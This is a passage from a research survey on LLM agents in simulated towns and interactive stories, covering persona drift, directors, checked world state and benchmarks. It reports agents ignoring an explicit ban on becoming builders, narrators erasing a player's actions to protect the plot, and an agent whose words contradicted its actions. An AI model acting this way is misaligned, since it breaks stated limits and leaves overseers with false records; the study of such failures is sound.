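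A bigger limitation for the author of a simulated town is that every version answered from memories that the full architecture had collected. The reduced versions never ran in Smallville, because separate runs would have diverged and made the answers hard to compare. The experiment therefore shows that reflection improves interviews, but it does not show whether a town without reflection would have had a party, or whether its characters would have stayed closer to their descriptions.

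A character can change completely and still be convincing, so believability does not show whether it has stayed within bounds. Believability was nevertheless the usual measure. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviews 35 papers on such simulations and finds that 22 relied on subjective judgements as their only primary form of validation.

### Closed shops and a one-person bathroom

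Smallville's shops close at around five, but a few characters went in later. Some also walked into the dormitory's one-person bathroom while it was occupied. The model seems to have treated it like other dormitory bathrooms, which usually hold several people. These were faults rather than drift, because the characters had never known the rules.

Lunch is a harder case. Many characters first chose the café, but as they learned about more places, some began going to the bar, which Park and colleagues had intended for the evening. They joke that the town may have developed an afternoon drinking habit, but suspect that the growing list of places made it harder for the model to pick a suitable one. An author couldn't tell from a log of visits which explanation is right, and would have to find out whether the characters had come to expect one another at the bar, which would make the habit a norm.

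Park and colleagues suggest writing the norms for the shops and the bathroom into the locations themselves, for example by calling the room a "one-person bathroom". This is sensible because the program turns the character's map into sentences and asks the model to choose a place, so the new name would be in the prompt when the model chooses. The author also wouldn't have to add a line about bathrooms to twenty-five personas.

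They suggest this as a likely remedy but did not test it. The character can still walk in if the model fails to recognize that the bathroom is occupied or to conclude that the character should wait. For a limit this simple, a runtime gate that counts the people in the room would be more reliable.

Information that changes is even harder to convey. Each character has its own copy of the map, which the program updates only when the character returns to an area. If the shop's status changed to "closed" at five o'clock, a character planning the trip from home would still have the old status. A permanent description such as "closes at five" would work better if the model also accounted for the time of day. The author can also describe only the norms that come to mind, and nobody thought to label the bathroom until characters had walked in on each other.

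Smallville also put few limits on how its world state could change. When a character used an object, the program prompted the model for the object's new state and recorded the answer. If Isabella made an espresso, the coffee machine changed from "off" to "brewing coffee". The Repair step in the previous section's plan for the fair used up the mason's bricks, but in Smallville the model could mark an oven as mended without any bricks.

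### Isabella takes up literature

The most instructive failure was that Isabella's interests gradually changed to match the many suggestions other characters made for her party. These included a session of Shakespeare readings and a professional networking event, and she rarely refused them even though they didn't fit her interests or character. When the researchers asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

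Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, changed Isabella's persona, because it also seemed to make the characters too polite and cooperative. Her politeness could plausibly have changed her persona through the program's memory. Each time Isabella accepts a suggestion, the program stores the conversation. When it next rebuilds the summary of her core characteristics, it can retrieve those conversations, and later prompts then describe her as someone who cares about Shakespeare. This explanation is only inferred from the design, since the researchers did not trace these steps.

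What happened to Isabella may also have happened to Klaus, a sociology student who is writing a paper about gentrification. In a sample interview, he says he is also interested in local politics, the development of medicines and mathematical patterns in nature. He could well have picked up these interests from his neighbours, since Smallville has an election, a pharmacy and a resident who composes music with mathematics. The researchers do not count his answer as a failure, and it is a believable thing for a student to say.

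A later experiment suggests that Isabella might have changed somewhat even if she had planned a literary party without talking to her neighbours. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, started with groups of eight identical agents and gave each agent a private briefing about how to divide a budget. Some groups then discussed the budget for 30 rounds. All the agents took a ten-question personality test before and after, and the researchers added up the changes across five traits. In one scenario the average change was 0.76 without discussion and 1.68 with it. Agents who used the same number of model calls to think about the budget alone changed by 1.45, a difference from 1.68 that was not statistically significant.

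No monitor caught any of this while the town was running, and the researchers found it only when they reviewed the run. They could have seen it earlier with little effort by asking each character the same few questions every evening and comparing the answers with the authored description.

### Keeping speech and action together in Minecraft

Smallville's characters go through their loop one step at a time. Altera wanted agents that could respond to a human player without delay, so it ran ten modules in parallel, including ones for memory, goals, social awareness, speech and physical skills. The modules read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state. Altera called the architecture PIANO, for Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration.

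Parallel modules can contradict each other. In one of Altera's examples, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her speech module replies "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her exploring, and Bob sets off to mine without the pickaxe she promised. To an onlooker this resembles a soft violation, although Abby's program never produced a plan to deceive Bob.

Altera added a module called the cognitive controller so that an agent's speech and actions follow from the same choice. The controller receives filtered information from the record the agent's modules share, makes one high-level decision and sends it to the other modules. Designers can also use the filter to partly shape an agent's character. For example, an agent whose controller always receives social information should be more sociable.

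Another module, action awareness, compares what the agent expected an action to do with what happened. It addresses errors such as when an agent says that it is eating a bagel, later reads its own statement, and concludes that it needs no food. Minecraft helps because the game keeps its own world state, so an agent can't mine with a pickaxe until the game has put one in its inventory, regardless of what the agent says. In a test of 25 agents who started with nothing and could not meet, those with the full architecture collected an average of 17 different items in half an hour, and removing action awareness lowered that number.

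### Farmers, guards and forbidden builders

For its experiments on specialisation, Altera placed 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes. They all had the same personality and goal, which was to survive together and create an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, the program showed each agent what the others were doing, and the agent chose a subgoal. GPT-4o then read each agent's recent subgoals and assigned it a role.

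The agents settled into different roles, such as farmer, miner, guard, explorer and blacksmith, and mostly kept them. Their actions matched their roles, with farmers gathering seeds and guards making fences. When Altera removed the social awareness module, the roles became similar across the village and kept changing. Altera repeated these simulations three times. It also tried giving villages other goals. Scouts and strategists appeared only in a village with a military goal, and curators and collectors only in one with an artistic goal.

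The comparison shows that information about the others was important. It makes sense that agents with the same personality and goal would make similar choices if they couldn't tell what anyone else was doing. But the appendix of *Project Sid* shows that the agents had more guidance than the word "autonomously" suggests. Altera had given them memories of where to find a farm, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore, so farming and mining were obvious choices. The prompt also instructed agents to set a new subgoal only if they had none or had already accomplished the current one. The roles were therefore stable partly because the agents followed that instruction, and a run without it would show how much difference it made.

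The same prompt included a bound, in capital letters, that agents could not build and were not to choose to be builders. *Project Sid* nevertheless lists builders among the roles and notes that they made fences. Either some agents ignored the instruction or GPT-4o applied the label too freely. The labels were certainly loose, since one agent classed as an engineer spent its time planning an automated farm, and the researchers concede that it could equally have been a farmer. In either case, an author who had relied on the instruction to keep builders out of the village would have had reason to check whether agents had followed it.

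### A tax law that agents could amend

The taxation experiment comes closest to testing an authored law. Twenty-five agents lived under a constitution that required them to put 20% of their possessions into community chests. Three more agents were influencers, who all campaigned for higher taxes or all for lower ones, and another agent managed elections remotely. Each run lasted 20 minutes and had ten tax collections.

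Five minutes into the run, the agents and influencers gave their opinions of the constitution. The election manager, also a language model, turned these opinions into amendments, and the 25 ordinary agents voted on them. The new constitution took effect at ten minutes, halfway through the run, with five collections still to come.

The agents paid about 20% before the tax rate changed, even though the influencers were already campaigning. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the agents cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. Pro-tax influencers had the opposite effect. Altera ran each version four times.

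In a control experiment, Altera froze the constitution, so that agents could complain and vote but the text stayed the same. Payments stayed the same too. The influencers affected what agents said and how they voted, but they affected payments only by changing the law. In another version, Altera removed the modules for social awareness, goals and grounding, and payments rose after the amendment whichever side the influencers were on.

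This is encouraging for an author who wants agents to respect a written rule. Nothing physically prevented the agents from keeping everything, and Altera had left out police because they would have been complicated to build, though in several runs an agent whose occupation was guard stood watch over the chests anyway. But the program also signalled to agents when it was time to pay, and they faced no hardship that would have tempted them to keep the fifth of their belongings they owed.

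The law held up much less well against amendment. Three influencers who had no vote could get it changed within minutes. Altera wrote into one anti-tax influencer's persona that 20% was far too high and that the rate should be around 5–10%, which is exactly the rate in the amended law from the example run. The sample persona for an ordinary agent, a builder, mentions construction and trade but no view about tax, and in each run all the influencers were on the same side. The experiment shows that a one-sided campaign can win over agents without firm opinions, but it doesn't show how a town with real disagreements would vote. If a town's author can't accept a tax rate below 15%, it is safest to make that minimum impossible to change by vote.

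### Twenty priests and the spaghetti keywords

Altera's largest reported experiment ran for two and a half hours, with 500 agents spread over six towns and the countryside. Twenty of them, all in the town of Meadowbrook, were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their personas described them as determined to convert as many people as possible and unable to resist inviting others to join. Altera generated the other agents' personalities at random.

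Altera counted agents who said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as direct converts, and those who said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as indirect converts. Both numbers rose steadily and had not levelled off after two hours. Priests and converts spread the words to other towns as they travelled.

The result is weaker than it sounds. An agent who declined to become a Pastafarian would count as a direct convert, and one discussing dinner might count as an indirect one. Agents could move up the scale but never down, so the combined number of converts could not fall, even if many of them lost interest. The experiment shows that a vocabulary spread from twenty agents who used it persistently. Altera could have learned more about belief by asking a sample of agents about their religion at intervals, as Park and colleagues did for the party, or by checking whether converts behaved differently.

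The same run also produced themes that nobody had planted. Agents in Woodhaven talked a lot about the environment, those in Clearwater liked pranks, and rural agents produced fewer such themes per head than those in the towns. After the run, a language model compiled a list of themes from the agents' goals. One entry was "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", the model's name for an error in which agents became fixated on one resource, so the list accidentally identified a fault of the kind a monitor is meant to catch.

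Woodhaven and Clearwater may have differed by chance rather than because they developed distinct cultures. Each town started with only 33 agents with random personalities, so Woodhaven may have received a few more environmentalists, and one run can't rule that out. Zheng and colleagues argue that each interacting population counts as a single observation, however many agents it contains, because the agents influence one another. By that standard, the 500 agents provide one observation of how a religion spreads, and Smallville's party is also one observation. Altera's four tax runs per condition are a better basis for a general claim, even though each had only 29 agents.

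The runs were also too short to test whether anything lasts. Altera's longest social experiment ran 50 agents with distinct personalities for four hours, or twelve days in the game. Introverts still received fewer social ties than extroverts, which suggests that this authored trait kept some influence for that long. The tax experiment ran for only ten minutes after the law was amended, which left no time for an agent to discover that nobody punished cheats and for its neighbours to copy it. Smallville ran for two days, and Isabella had already changed by then. Akkil and colleagues later ran five towns for 15 days each, long enough for some of these slower changes to appear.

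## Language-model directors and checked world state

Smallville lacked two things that the older drama managers had. Nobody reminded Isabella's guests about her party, and nothing stopped the model from marking a broken oven as fixed. A director built on a language model can address the first problem, and a checked world state can address the second by controlling which of the model's statements become true. An author may well need both, since a director alone could bring guests to the party through a locked door, and a checked world state alone could leave the party without guests.

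### StoryVerse's abstract acts

StoryVerse, which Wang and colleagues built on GPT-4 in 2024, lets an author write turning points without deciding who will take part in them. Each of these "abstract acts" has a goal, such as a life-threatening accident, and prerequisites, which can concern the state of the world, the player's actions, or whether another act has succeeded or failed. An act can also contain placeholders for characters who haven't been chosen yet. If the first act calls the victim X, a later one can require somebody to save X.

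In the invented town, the author might write an act in which somebody accuses X of a theft that X did not commit, and make a missing loaf its prerequisite. A second act, in which Y clears X's name, would require the first. At each step the program checks whether the prerequisites of any waiting act hold. Until they do, the characters decide for themselves what to do, much as in Smallville. If a loaf disappears on the fourth day, the director takes over.

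The director prompts the model for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, then collects three kinds of criticism. The model evaluates whether the plot is coherent. The program runs the sequence in a simulated copy of the game to check whether the actions are possible. Finally, for each action, the model plays the character involved and evaluates whether that character has a reason to do it. If the plan has the miller accuse the carter, a close friend, the model should produce an objection that the director can use to revise the plan.

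This last check is valuable to an author who cares about personas, but it is only advisory. The director stops revising when the plan can run or when it reaches its revision limit, which was two in the prototype. Because the accusation was technically possible, the miller could accuse a friend for no reason.

Wang and colleagues tried the same four acts, on the theme that kindness is never wasted, in two worlds. In one, a dove rescues an ant from the water and the ant later saves the dove from a hunter. In the other, a small version of Smallville, an artist helps a music student with an injured ankle, and the student's music later restores the artist's motivation. Another character, Isabella, took no part because she was busy with her party. When the researchers marked the ant as dead, the director adapted the story to the remaining characters. These examples show that the acts are flexible,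 but without a systematic evaluation, an author can't tell how often the director would reach a goal or make characters act without a motive.

### IBSEN's director and actors

*IBSEN* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives each character its own actor agent and has a director instruct them. For each plot objective, the director writes an outline, then a draft script that sets the order of speakers and roughly what they say. Actors given the drafted line often repeated it unchanged, and actors given no guidance could lead the plot away from the objective. The director therefore gives the actor the outline, a brief synopsis of the line and a few keywords, and the actor writes the line. After each reply, the director checks whether the dialogue has reached the objective.

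The researchers tested this on a modern adaptation of Henrik Ibsen's play *Hedda Gabler* with 14 objectives. They generated ten plays with GPT-3.5, for a total of 140 objectives. If an objective was still incomplete after nine turns, the program marked it as complete and moved on, which happened 11 times. The director decided when the other objectives were complete. Compared with human judgements, nearly one in five of its "complete" verdicts was wrong, and it missed more than a quarter of the real completions. In the town, such a director might mark the public trial as complete before it had taken place.

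A human can also join the play as a journalist, and the director rewrites its outline after each of the journalist's actions. The director usually still reached the objective when the player seldom acted. It was less likely to do so when the player interrupted often, because it tended to engage with the player in its new outlines. In a town of ten characters with their own plans, each character could interrupt the director in the same way.

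The director also had trouble getting the actors to behave unpleasantly. The author wanted Hedda to be devastated when her husband George took over a dead rival's work, but the actor playing Hedda congratulated him. Han and colleagues suspect the model's safety training caused this, and GPT-4 Turbo had the same tendency. Isabella was too agreeable in Smallville, which had no director, so a director's instructions may not overcome a disposition that comes with the model.

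### Concordia's game master

The game master in the Concordia software library does some directing and some checking. In the first version, which Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) described in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, characters can only attempt actions. If the baker's model writes that the baker buys ten sacks of flour, the game master then writes an event statement, a sentence recording the result of the attempt. It also keeps the state of the world consistent, tells characters what they can observe, and settles conflicts, such as when the baker and the carter both reach for the last sack.

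The designer can choose certain facts, called grounded variables, for the game master to track and check. If money is one of them and the baker has three coins, the game master can refuse a purchase that costs ten and tell the baker that the action was invalid. These checks cover only the variables the designer chose. If the designer grounded money but left out door locks, a locked door stays shut only if the model accounts for the lock.

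The version that Vezhnevets and colleagues described in 2025 builds the game master from interchangeable components, as it does characters, so designers can move it towards either role. *Elsewise*, by Wang and colleagues, makes its game master more of a director. The story's author writes rules that pair a condition with an effect, such as "if a crowd gathers outside the bakery, the mayor arrives". After each round, the system checks every rule and steers the story towards the effects of those that apply. Conditions and effects are written in ordinary sentences, so what counts as a crowd is open to interpretation.

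*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses Concordia to simulate laboratory experiments and controls it more tightly. It divides each experiment into scenes that fix the place, the characters available and any events that must occur. Characters can describe their intentions freely, but the game master keeps the results within the experimental procedure. This approach suits an experiment with a known sequence of stages better than a simulated town meant to surprise its author for weeks.

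### Who decides whether the door is open

Huang, Li and Fang (2026), in *Orchestrated Reality*, treat a stored record as the authority on the state of the world. Their program keeps this record in structured files, with entries for such things as a character's position, and the model can only propose changes to them. Suppose the bakery door is locked and the guard has the key, but the carter announces that the door is open and walks in. The program handles the turn in four steps.

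1. **Plan.** The program collects the entries that bear on the moment, including the carter's position and the state of the door, and puts them in the model's prompt with what the carter is trying to do.
2. **Diff.** The model returns a passage of story and a list of proposed changes. It may go along with the carter, describe the door swinging open, and propose setting the door to "open" and the carter's position to "bakery".
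3. **Validate.** The program tests each change separately. The new value must have the right format, the character must have permission to change that entry, and the change must obey the rules of the world. Here the rules say that opening a locked door takes the key, so the program rejects the change to the door.
4. **Apply.** The program saves the changes that passed and adds the turn to a log. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the whole record, which identifies the new state exactly.

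The next prompt again takes its facts from the record, so the model reads that the door is locked, however confidently the carter spoke.

The third and fourth steps amount to

Valid(*δ*) = SchemaOK(*δ*) ∧ PermOK(*δ*) ∧ RuleOK(*δ*)

*s*ₜ₊₁ = Apply(*s*ₜ, {*δ* : Valid(*δ*)})

where *δ* is one proposed change, *s*ₜ is the record at turn *t*, and ∧ means "and". The second line keeps every valid change even if the program has rejected another from the same list. That matters for the carter, whose change of position may be valid by itself. Unless the author has also written a rule that nobody can enter through a locked door, the carter ends up inside a locked bakery. Checked state thus brings back some of the labour of writing preconditions that limited the older planners.

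The rules should also come from outside the model's latest reply. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* describes a platform in which the model can invent a new operation and write its preconditions when a command matches no existing operation. The program then checks that those preconditions hold. If the model invented "shoulder the door open" and required only that the carter be standing beside the door, the program would let the carter in.

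Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their program doesn't validate the narration. An audience could read that the door swung open while the record still lists it as locked, unless the program narrates the refusal and has the carter bounce off the door. They suspect that narrated refusals make actions feel more consequential, but they base this on informal use by about five testers. Details that aren't in the record can also change. During a 24-turn session, one character's missing finger moved between the left and right hands.

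The researchers also searched their play logs for incidents that show the design working, and found 15. In one, something the story had named came back sixteen turns later because the program had put its entry in the prompt again. These incidents show that the mechanism runs, but no one has yet measured how it compares with a model that has no checked record. The current system serves one human player, and the researchers leave characters who each run on their own model to future work. A town of ten such characters would test whether one component can keep up with all their proposals.

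### A hundred films and a difficult player

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, measured how well models keep a story consistent when nothing blocks their mistakes. They turned plot synopses of 100 films into small worlds, each with a role for a player. Each world has a ledger of facts that are true at the start (about 17 on average), a reference plot of about 15 steps, and about 12 commitments of three types. An invariant must stay true during a specified part of the story, an ordering requires one event to come before another, and an achievement is a goal the player must reach.

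In the *Iron Man* world, for example, the ledger records that Tony Stark has not begun to build any armour, and an ordering requires his forced labour in a workshop to come first. If the player opens by putting on the armour and flying away, a narrator that describes the flight contradicts the ledger and breaks the ordering.

Gemini 2.5 Flash played the difficult player, knowing only what the story had revealed. Its instructions suggested making premature accusations, trying to enter places too early or bypass obstacles, questioning other characters with hostility, misusing objects, trying to derail the scene, and making absurd requests that belonged in other worlds. It had to stay within the story, so it could not ask for the narrator's hidden instructions.

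After each reply, Gemini also acted as an auditor, checking for contradictions of the ledger, broken commitments, and replies that ignored the player's action. The narrator could block an action if the story acknowledged it and explained the outcome. If a second check confirmed a conflict, the run ended. Otherwise the auditor updated the ledger and play continued for up to 100 turns. Under the auditor's instructions, a character's statement did not automatically become a fact, which covers cases like the carter's.

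| Narrator | Average turns | Plot progress (%) | Commitments satisfied (%) | Fact conflicts (%) | Commitment conflicts (%) | Player ignored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.92 | 9.94 | 11.22 | 40 | 24 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.80 | 10.57 | 10.90 | 64 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.76 | 13.16 | 10.60 | 68 | 33 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.88 | 15.40 | 13.42 | 55 | 32 | 23 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.87 | 12.07 | 10.37 | 65 | 47 | 12 |
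| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.88 | 10.26 | 5.18 | 66 | 54 | 11 |

The last three columns overlap because one reply can contain several kinds of conflict. GPT-5.2 lasted longest, but only 42% of its stories were still free of conflict after 20 turns. Of all 600 runs, 3.5% reached the 100-turn limit without a conflict, and only a few completed every achievement. A run can also last long because little happens in it. In *Iron Man*, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns and reached one of the 13 plot steps.

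The narrators made these mistakes even though their prompts included the current facts and commitments. In one run based on *Alien*, the ledger placed a character named Dallas on the bridge, but the narrator put him in a doorway, remarked that he was not on the bridge, and never explained how he had moved. An author who only shows the model the record is still relying on it to follow an instruction, so the author also needs a way to check the reply.

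The prompt also told narrators that their highest priority was to advance the plot, which may have encouraged some of them to erase what the player did. Erasing events to protect the plot damages the record a director should work from. In a *Casino Royale* run, for example, the player pointed out two suspects to security, and the narrator made both vanish as if they had never been there.

Ma and colleagues ran further tests with GPT-4o-mini. When the player cooperated, the average run lengthened from 22 to 46 turns and commitment conflicts fell from 26% to 9%, but fact conflicts only fell from 60% to 56%. Most of the contradictions therefore didn't depend on an uncooperative player, and a town of cooperative characters would still need checks. Adding a memory system called HiAgent cut commitment conflicts to 4%, but the share of runs in which the narrator ignored the player rose from 13%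 to 38%. The researchers think the system's summaries lost details of what the player had done.

The auditor seems reliable enough for these conclusions. GPT-4o-mini's rate of fact conflicts stayed between 60% and 67% across three auditor models, and human experts disputed only four of 100 results. A human narrator also showed that the task is possible. In *Iron Man*, the narrator handled all 19 of the player's interventions, reached every plot step and completed every achievement, while five of the six models failed within four turns. One person's result on one film doesn't show how well human narrators do on average.

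GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may well do better. The benchmark also ended each run at the first conflict, whereas a working system could discard the faulty reply and request another. Its scores are best read as a measure of how often a runtime gate would have to reject a reply.

### Few systems check at runtime

*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury et al., 2026) reviewed 42 papers on characters driven by language models. Of these, 38 used prompt templates as a means of control, 29 connected the characters to the world state, and only two built runtime guardrails into the system. The connection to the world state was usually a text summary of the character's surroundings, placed in the prompt. The narrators in the film benchmark also had this kind of summary.

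Some of the other 40 systems also had hard limits. The two guardrails are safety filters, and in 15 systems the model sends commands to a game engine, which may itself reject impossible ones, as Minecraft's inventory did in Project Sid. One system in the review avoids the problem by having the model write several versions of each line before release. A simple program then chooses among them during play. This lets the author read everything a character might say, but the character can no longer improvise.

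Speed may be one reason for the shortage of guardrails. Mian and colleagues found that games using large models over the internet took between 2.6 and 15 seconds to respond, and every further model call adds to that delay. Checking a simple rule about a locked door takes almost no time, but having a second model read each reply for contradictions is much slower. The delay is more acceptable in a town with no human players.

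### When the plot and the persona disagree

*DiaryPlay* (2025), which helps people turn everyday stories into interactive ones, points out that keeping a character consistent can conflict with keeping the plot coherent. In *OPEN-THEATRE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of dividing control between these two goals. They used scripts adapted from *Detective Conan*, *Harry Potter* and *Romeo and Juliet*, simulated players with ten personalities, and had GPT-4o score the results out of 5. These are the scores without their added memory system.

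| Arrangement | Character consistency | Plot adherence | Coordination | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent plays everybody | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 12.1 |
| A director and separate actors | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 34.5 |
| A director and one shared actor | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 20.5 |

Separate actors stayed in character the most and followed the plot the least. A language model gave the scores, so small differences mean little, but the gaps between the first two rows are large. They also fit what an author would expect, because one agent playing every character can arrange a quarrel more easily than two agents that each have their own reasons to avoid it.

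Direction doesn't always weaken characters. When Han and colleagues removed the director's instructions from *IBSEN*, characterisation scores fell along with story scores, though only slightly and over just five plays. In *Towards Self-Evolving Narrative Systems*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people play a story with and without authored structure. The structured version scored half a point higher out of 5 for both coherence and character consistency, but 0.2 lower for players' sense of influence. In the unstructured version, one player killed an enemy and then typed that the enemy was only injured, and another character believed it. One player complained that every choice in the structured version led back to the same ending.

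A director can help a character by telling it what it needs to know about the situation. But a director can cause problems when the plot requires something the persona would refuse. Suppose the author wants a jailbreak on the eighth day, and the strict and honest guard has the only key. A forceful director could have the guard sell it. The guard could later reflect on the sale and conclude that taking bribes is in character, so the director would have caused the drift it was meant to prevent. StoryVerse's check on motives might catch this and lead to a better plan, such as having the prisoner's sister steal the key.

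A director can also change agents' behaviour without giving orders. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), the story around a task explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in agents' behaviour as their assigned personas did. If that holds in a simulated town, a director who frames a scene as a siege may make a guard act more harshly than the persona's author intended.

Letting characters act on their own can also pull a story away from what its author intended. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* compared three managers on a story based on Little Red Riding Hood, running 100 simulated sessions with each. All three kept a checked record of facts. The manager that let characters act autonomously scored 0.04 out of 1 for preserving the author's intended story, while the one that mainly responded to the player scored 0.47. Part of that gap comes from the scoring,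 which counts only authored material. The third manager added repairs when the story got stuck, which raised the share of completed stories from 52% to 80% but lowered the player's agency from 0.44 to 0.27.

A checked record helps even less with tone. Ma and colleagues note that a story without contradictions can still be flat. In a town that its author meant to be friendly, the neighbours might become a little more sarcastic each day while every loaf, coin and door in the record stayed correct. The author could add "the town is friendly" as an invariant, but somebody would then have to decide how much sarcasm breaks it. A hundred cutting remarks from the baker over two weeks may be harmful even though one is harmless, so a check that reads one reply at a time could pass them all.

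## Whether agents keep the values they are assigned

A checked record of a simulated world can show where a guard is standing and who holds a key, but not whether the guard is still strict and honest. Checking that requires comparing what the character says and does with its persona. Atif and colleagues made this comparison for about 1,200 characters, measuring how well they took on their personas at the start and how well they kept them over later conversations.

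### Personas built from a survey

The personas were based on respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people about topics including religion, family, work and politics. Its seventh wave covers roughly 90,000 people in 66 countries. Atif and colleagues excluded people with missing details or from regions with few respondents, then drew 1,200 of the rest at random. Each persona kept the respondent's age, country, religion, education and job, and GPT-4o added an invented name and a 100-word biography.

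The values came from the person's answers to ten questions that social scientists use to compare cultures on two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and authority, to secular-rational ones, such as science and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and creativity. A persona could be at either end of an axis or in the middle. The researchers also randomly assigned each persona a communication style, which made it more or less persuasive and more or less receptive to others' arguments.

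The characters then talked in pairs about topics tied to their occupations. For example, two farmers from different cultures might argue about limits on water use. Each character had about six conversations, each with a new partner and lasting about ten turns. After each conversation, a model summarised the discussion and its likely effect on the character's values, and the program included this summary in later prompts. The researchers ran everything with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model. All three are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

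### Most failures came at the start

Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, rated each character on a five-point scale for each axis, for example from strongly traditional through balanced to strongly secular-rational. It gave one rating for the first two conversations and another for the whole history, and a character counted as having drifted if the two differed. Under strict scoring, a character assigned traditional values counted as faithful only if it was rated as leaning or strongly traditional. Lenient scoring also accepted "balanced".

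| Model | Faithful at the start, strict (%) | Faithful at the start, lenient (%) | Drifted, strict (%) | Drifted, lenient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 52.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6 | 47.5 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1 | 37.1 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

Nearly half of GPT-4o's personas failed to show their assigned values at the outset even under lenient scoring, and more than half of every model's personas failed under strict scoring. Fewer than 7% drifted later. At GPT-4o's strict-scoring rates, five or six of the invented town's ten characters would never have shown the values their author wrote, and probably none would change afterwards.

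The population's overall mix of values also ended up far from the survey's. About 10% of the personas were assigned both traditional and survival values, but at the end the judge placed 18% of GPT-4o's characters in that group, and 37% and 39% for the other two models. Characters in the middle of both axes became rarer. Atif and colleagues describe this as a distortion produced by repeated interaction, but they compared the final ratings with the assigned values, so the difference includes any failure to express those values from the start. Because there was so little drift, most of the gap had probably opened within the first two conversations.

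A persuasive communication style was the most consistent predictor of failure, multiplying the odds by about five for GPT-4o and by more than three for the other models. The researchers suspect that an instruction to persuade brings out general habits of argument from the model's training that conflict with the persona. The author of a simulated town may therefore want to test persuasive characters first.

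Biographical detail also seemed to make agents less faithful to their assigned values. When the researchers removed it and left only the values, GPT-4o's strict faithfulness rose from 44% to 71%. But this test used just 82 characters, spread evenly across the possible combinations of values, so some of the improvement may come from the different mix of characters.

### What the scoring could miss

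Inferring someone's values from a conversation is difficult, and people disagree about it. Two human annotators rated 40 of the conversations, and their agreement with the judge was 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was much higher for one annotator (0.67) than for the other (0.35). Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate.

They also explain the scoring rules only for personas at one end of an axis. If strict scoring rejects every "balanced" rating, a persona assigned the middle position can't pass. Personas in the middle failed much more often than the others, so the scoring may account for part of the failure rate.

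The drift figures are probably too low. The overall rating includes the first two conversations, which are about a third of a typical character's history. If a character abandoned its values only in its last conversation, the earlier five could easily outweigh the change. The same judge also produced both ratings in a single reply, which may have made them more consistent. It would be better to rate the first two and last two conversations separately, with each judge seeing only one pair.

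The characters' instructions may also have contributed to their stability. Each prompt included a reminder that values are "deeply ingrained" and take time and repeated engagement to change. An author could reasonably use such a reminder to keep characters steady, but it makes the experiment less informative about characters without it.

### An identity that agents can edit

Atif and colleagues' characters could reconsider their values but not rewrite their personas. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite theirs. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where each agent loses water every turn and dies when it runs out. A device in the centre produces about 37 units of water per turn, while the full population loses 25, 50 or 75, depending on the condition.

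Each agent has two profiles, which list its values, personality, goals and moral boundaries. A boundary is a sentence such as "I will not kill a child", and the program doesn't enforce it. The first profile never changes. The second begins as a copy of the first, and the agent may edit it during a reflection, which the program triggers the same way as in Smallville. Every prompt includes both profiles, so the original always stays in the agent's context.

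The personas ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Over nine pilot runs, the agents added 111 boundaries, and 27 concerned self-deception, more than any other theme. Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In six of the nine runs, Hale, a trader who profits from shortages, died before reflecting. In another run, he revised his profile five times and eventually described himself as capable of self-deception, although he had not completed any trades.

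Ng and colleagues warn against concluding that these agents learned honesty from living in the desert. They measured edits to a self-description, and they haven't tested whether Seraveth behaved any differently after adding that boundary. Showing an agent its old and current profiles and asking whether it has changed may also encourage it to describe a change, even though the prompt says most reflections change nothing. The researchers had no comparison run without the personas, so they can't separate the effect of scarcity from preferences the model acquired in training. Agents who died early had no chance to revise their profiles, so the sample over-represents survivors. The researchers also identified the self-deception theme after looking at the boundaries, and no independent raters have confirmed it.

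Counting new boundaries can also mislead, because agents can gain boundaries without becoming kinder. In one run with the lowest water cost, the ruthless agents gained a net nine boundaries, but when the researchers classified the changes, they found a net gain of only one boundary that protects others.

A second experiment varied how much had to happen before an agent reflected. Within 40 turns, five of 25 agents revised their profiles at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one, and one at the highest. This mainly shows that agents revise more often when they have more opportunities.

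The two profiles are still useful to an author because a program can compare them and report every edit. They would be less useful for a character like Smallville's Isabella, who agreed to other people's suggestions until her own interests changed. The comparison would miss that change if she never edited her profile.

### When social change is only persona loss

Characters may gradually drift back towards the language model's polite default, and an author could mistake this for a change in the society. Suppose arrests in the town fall steadily for three weeks, and neighbours begin to forgive one another's debts. The author might conclude that the town has developed a norm of mercy, but drift would lower arrests in the same way even if the characters had no influence on one another.

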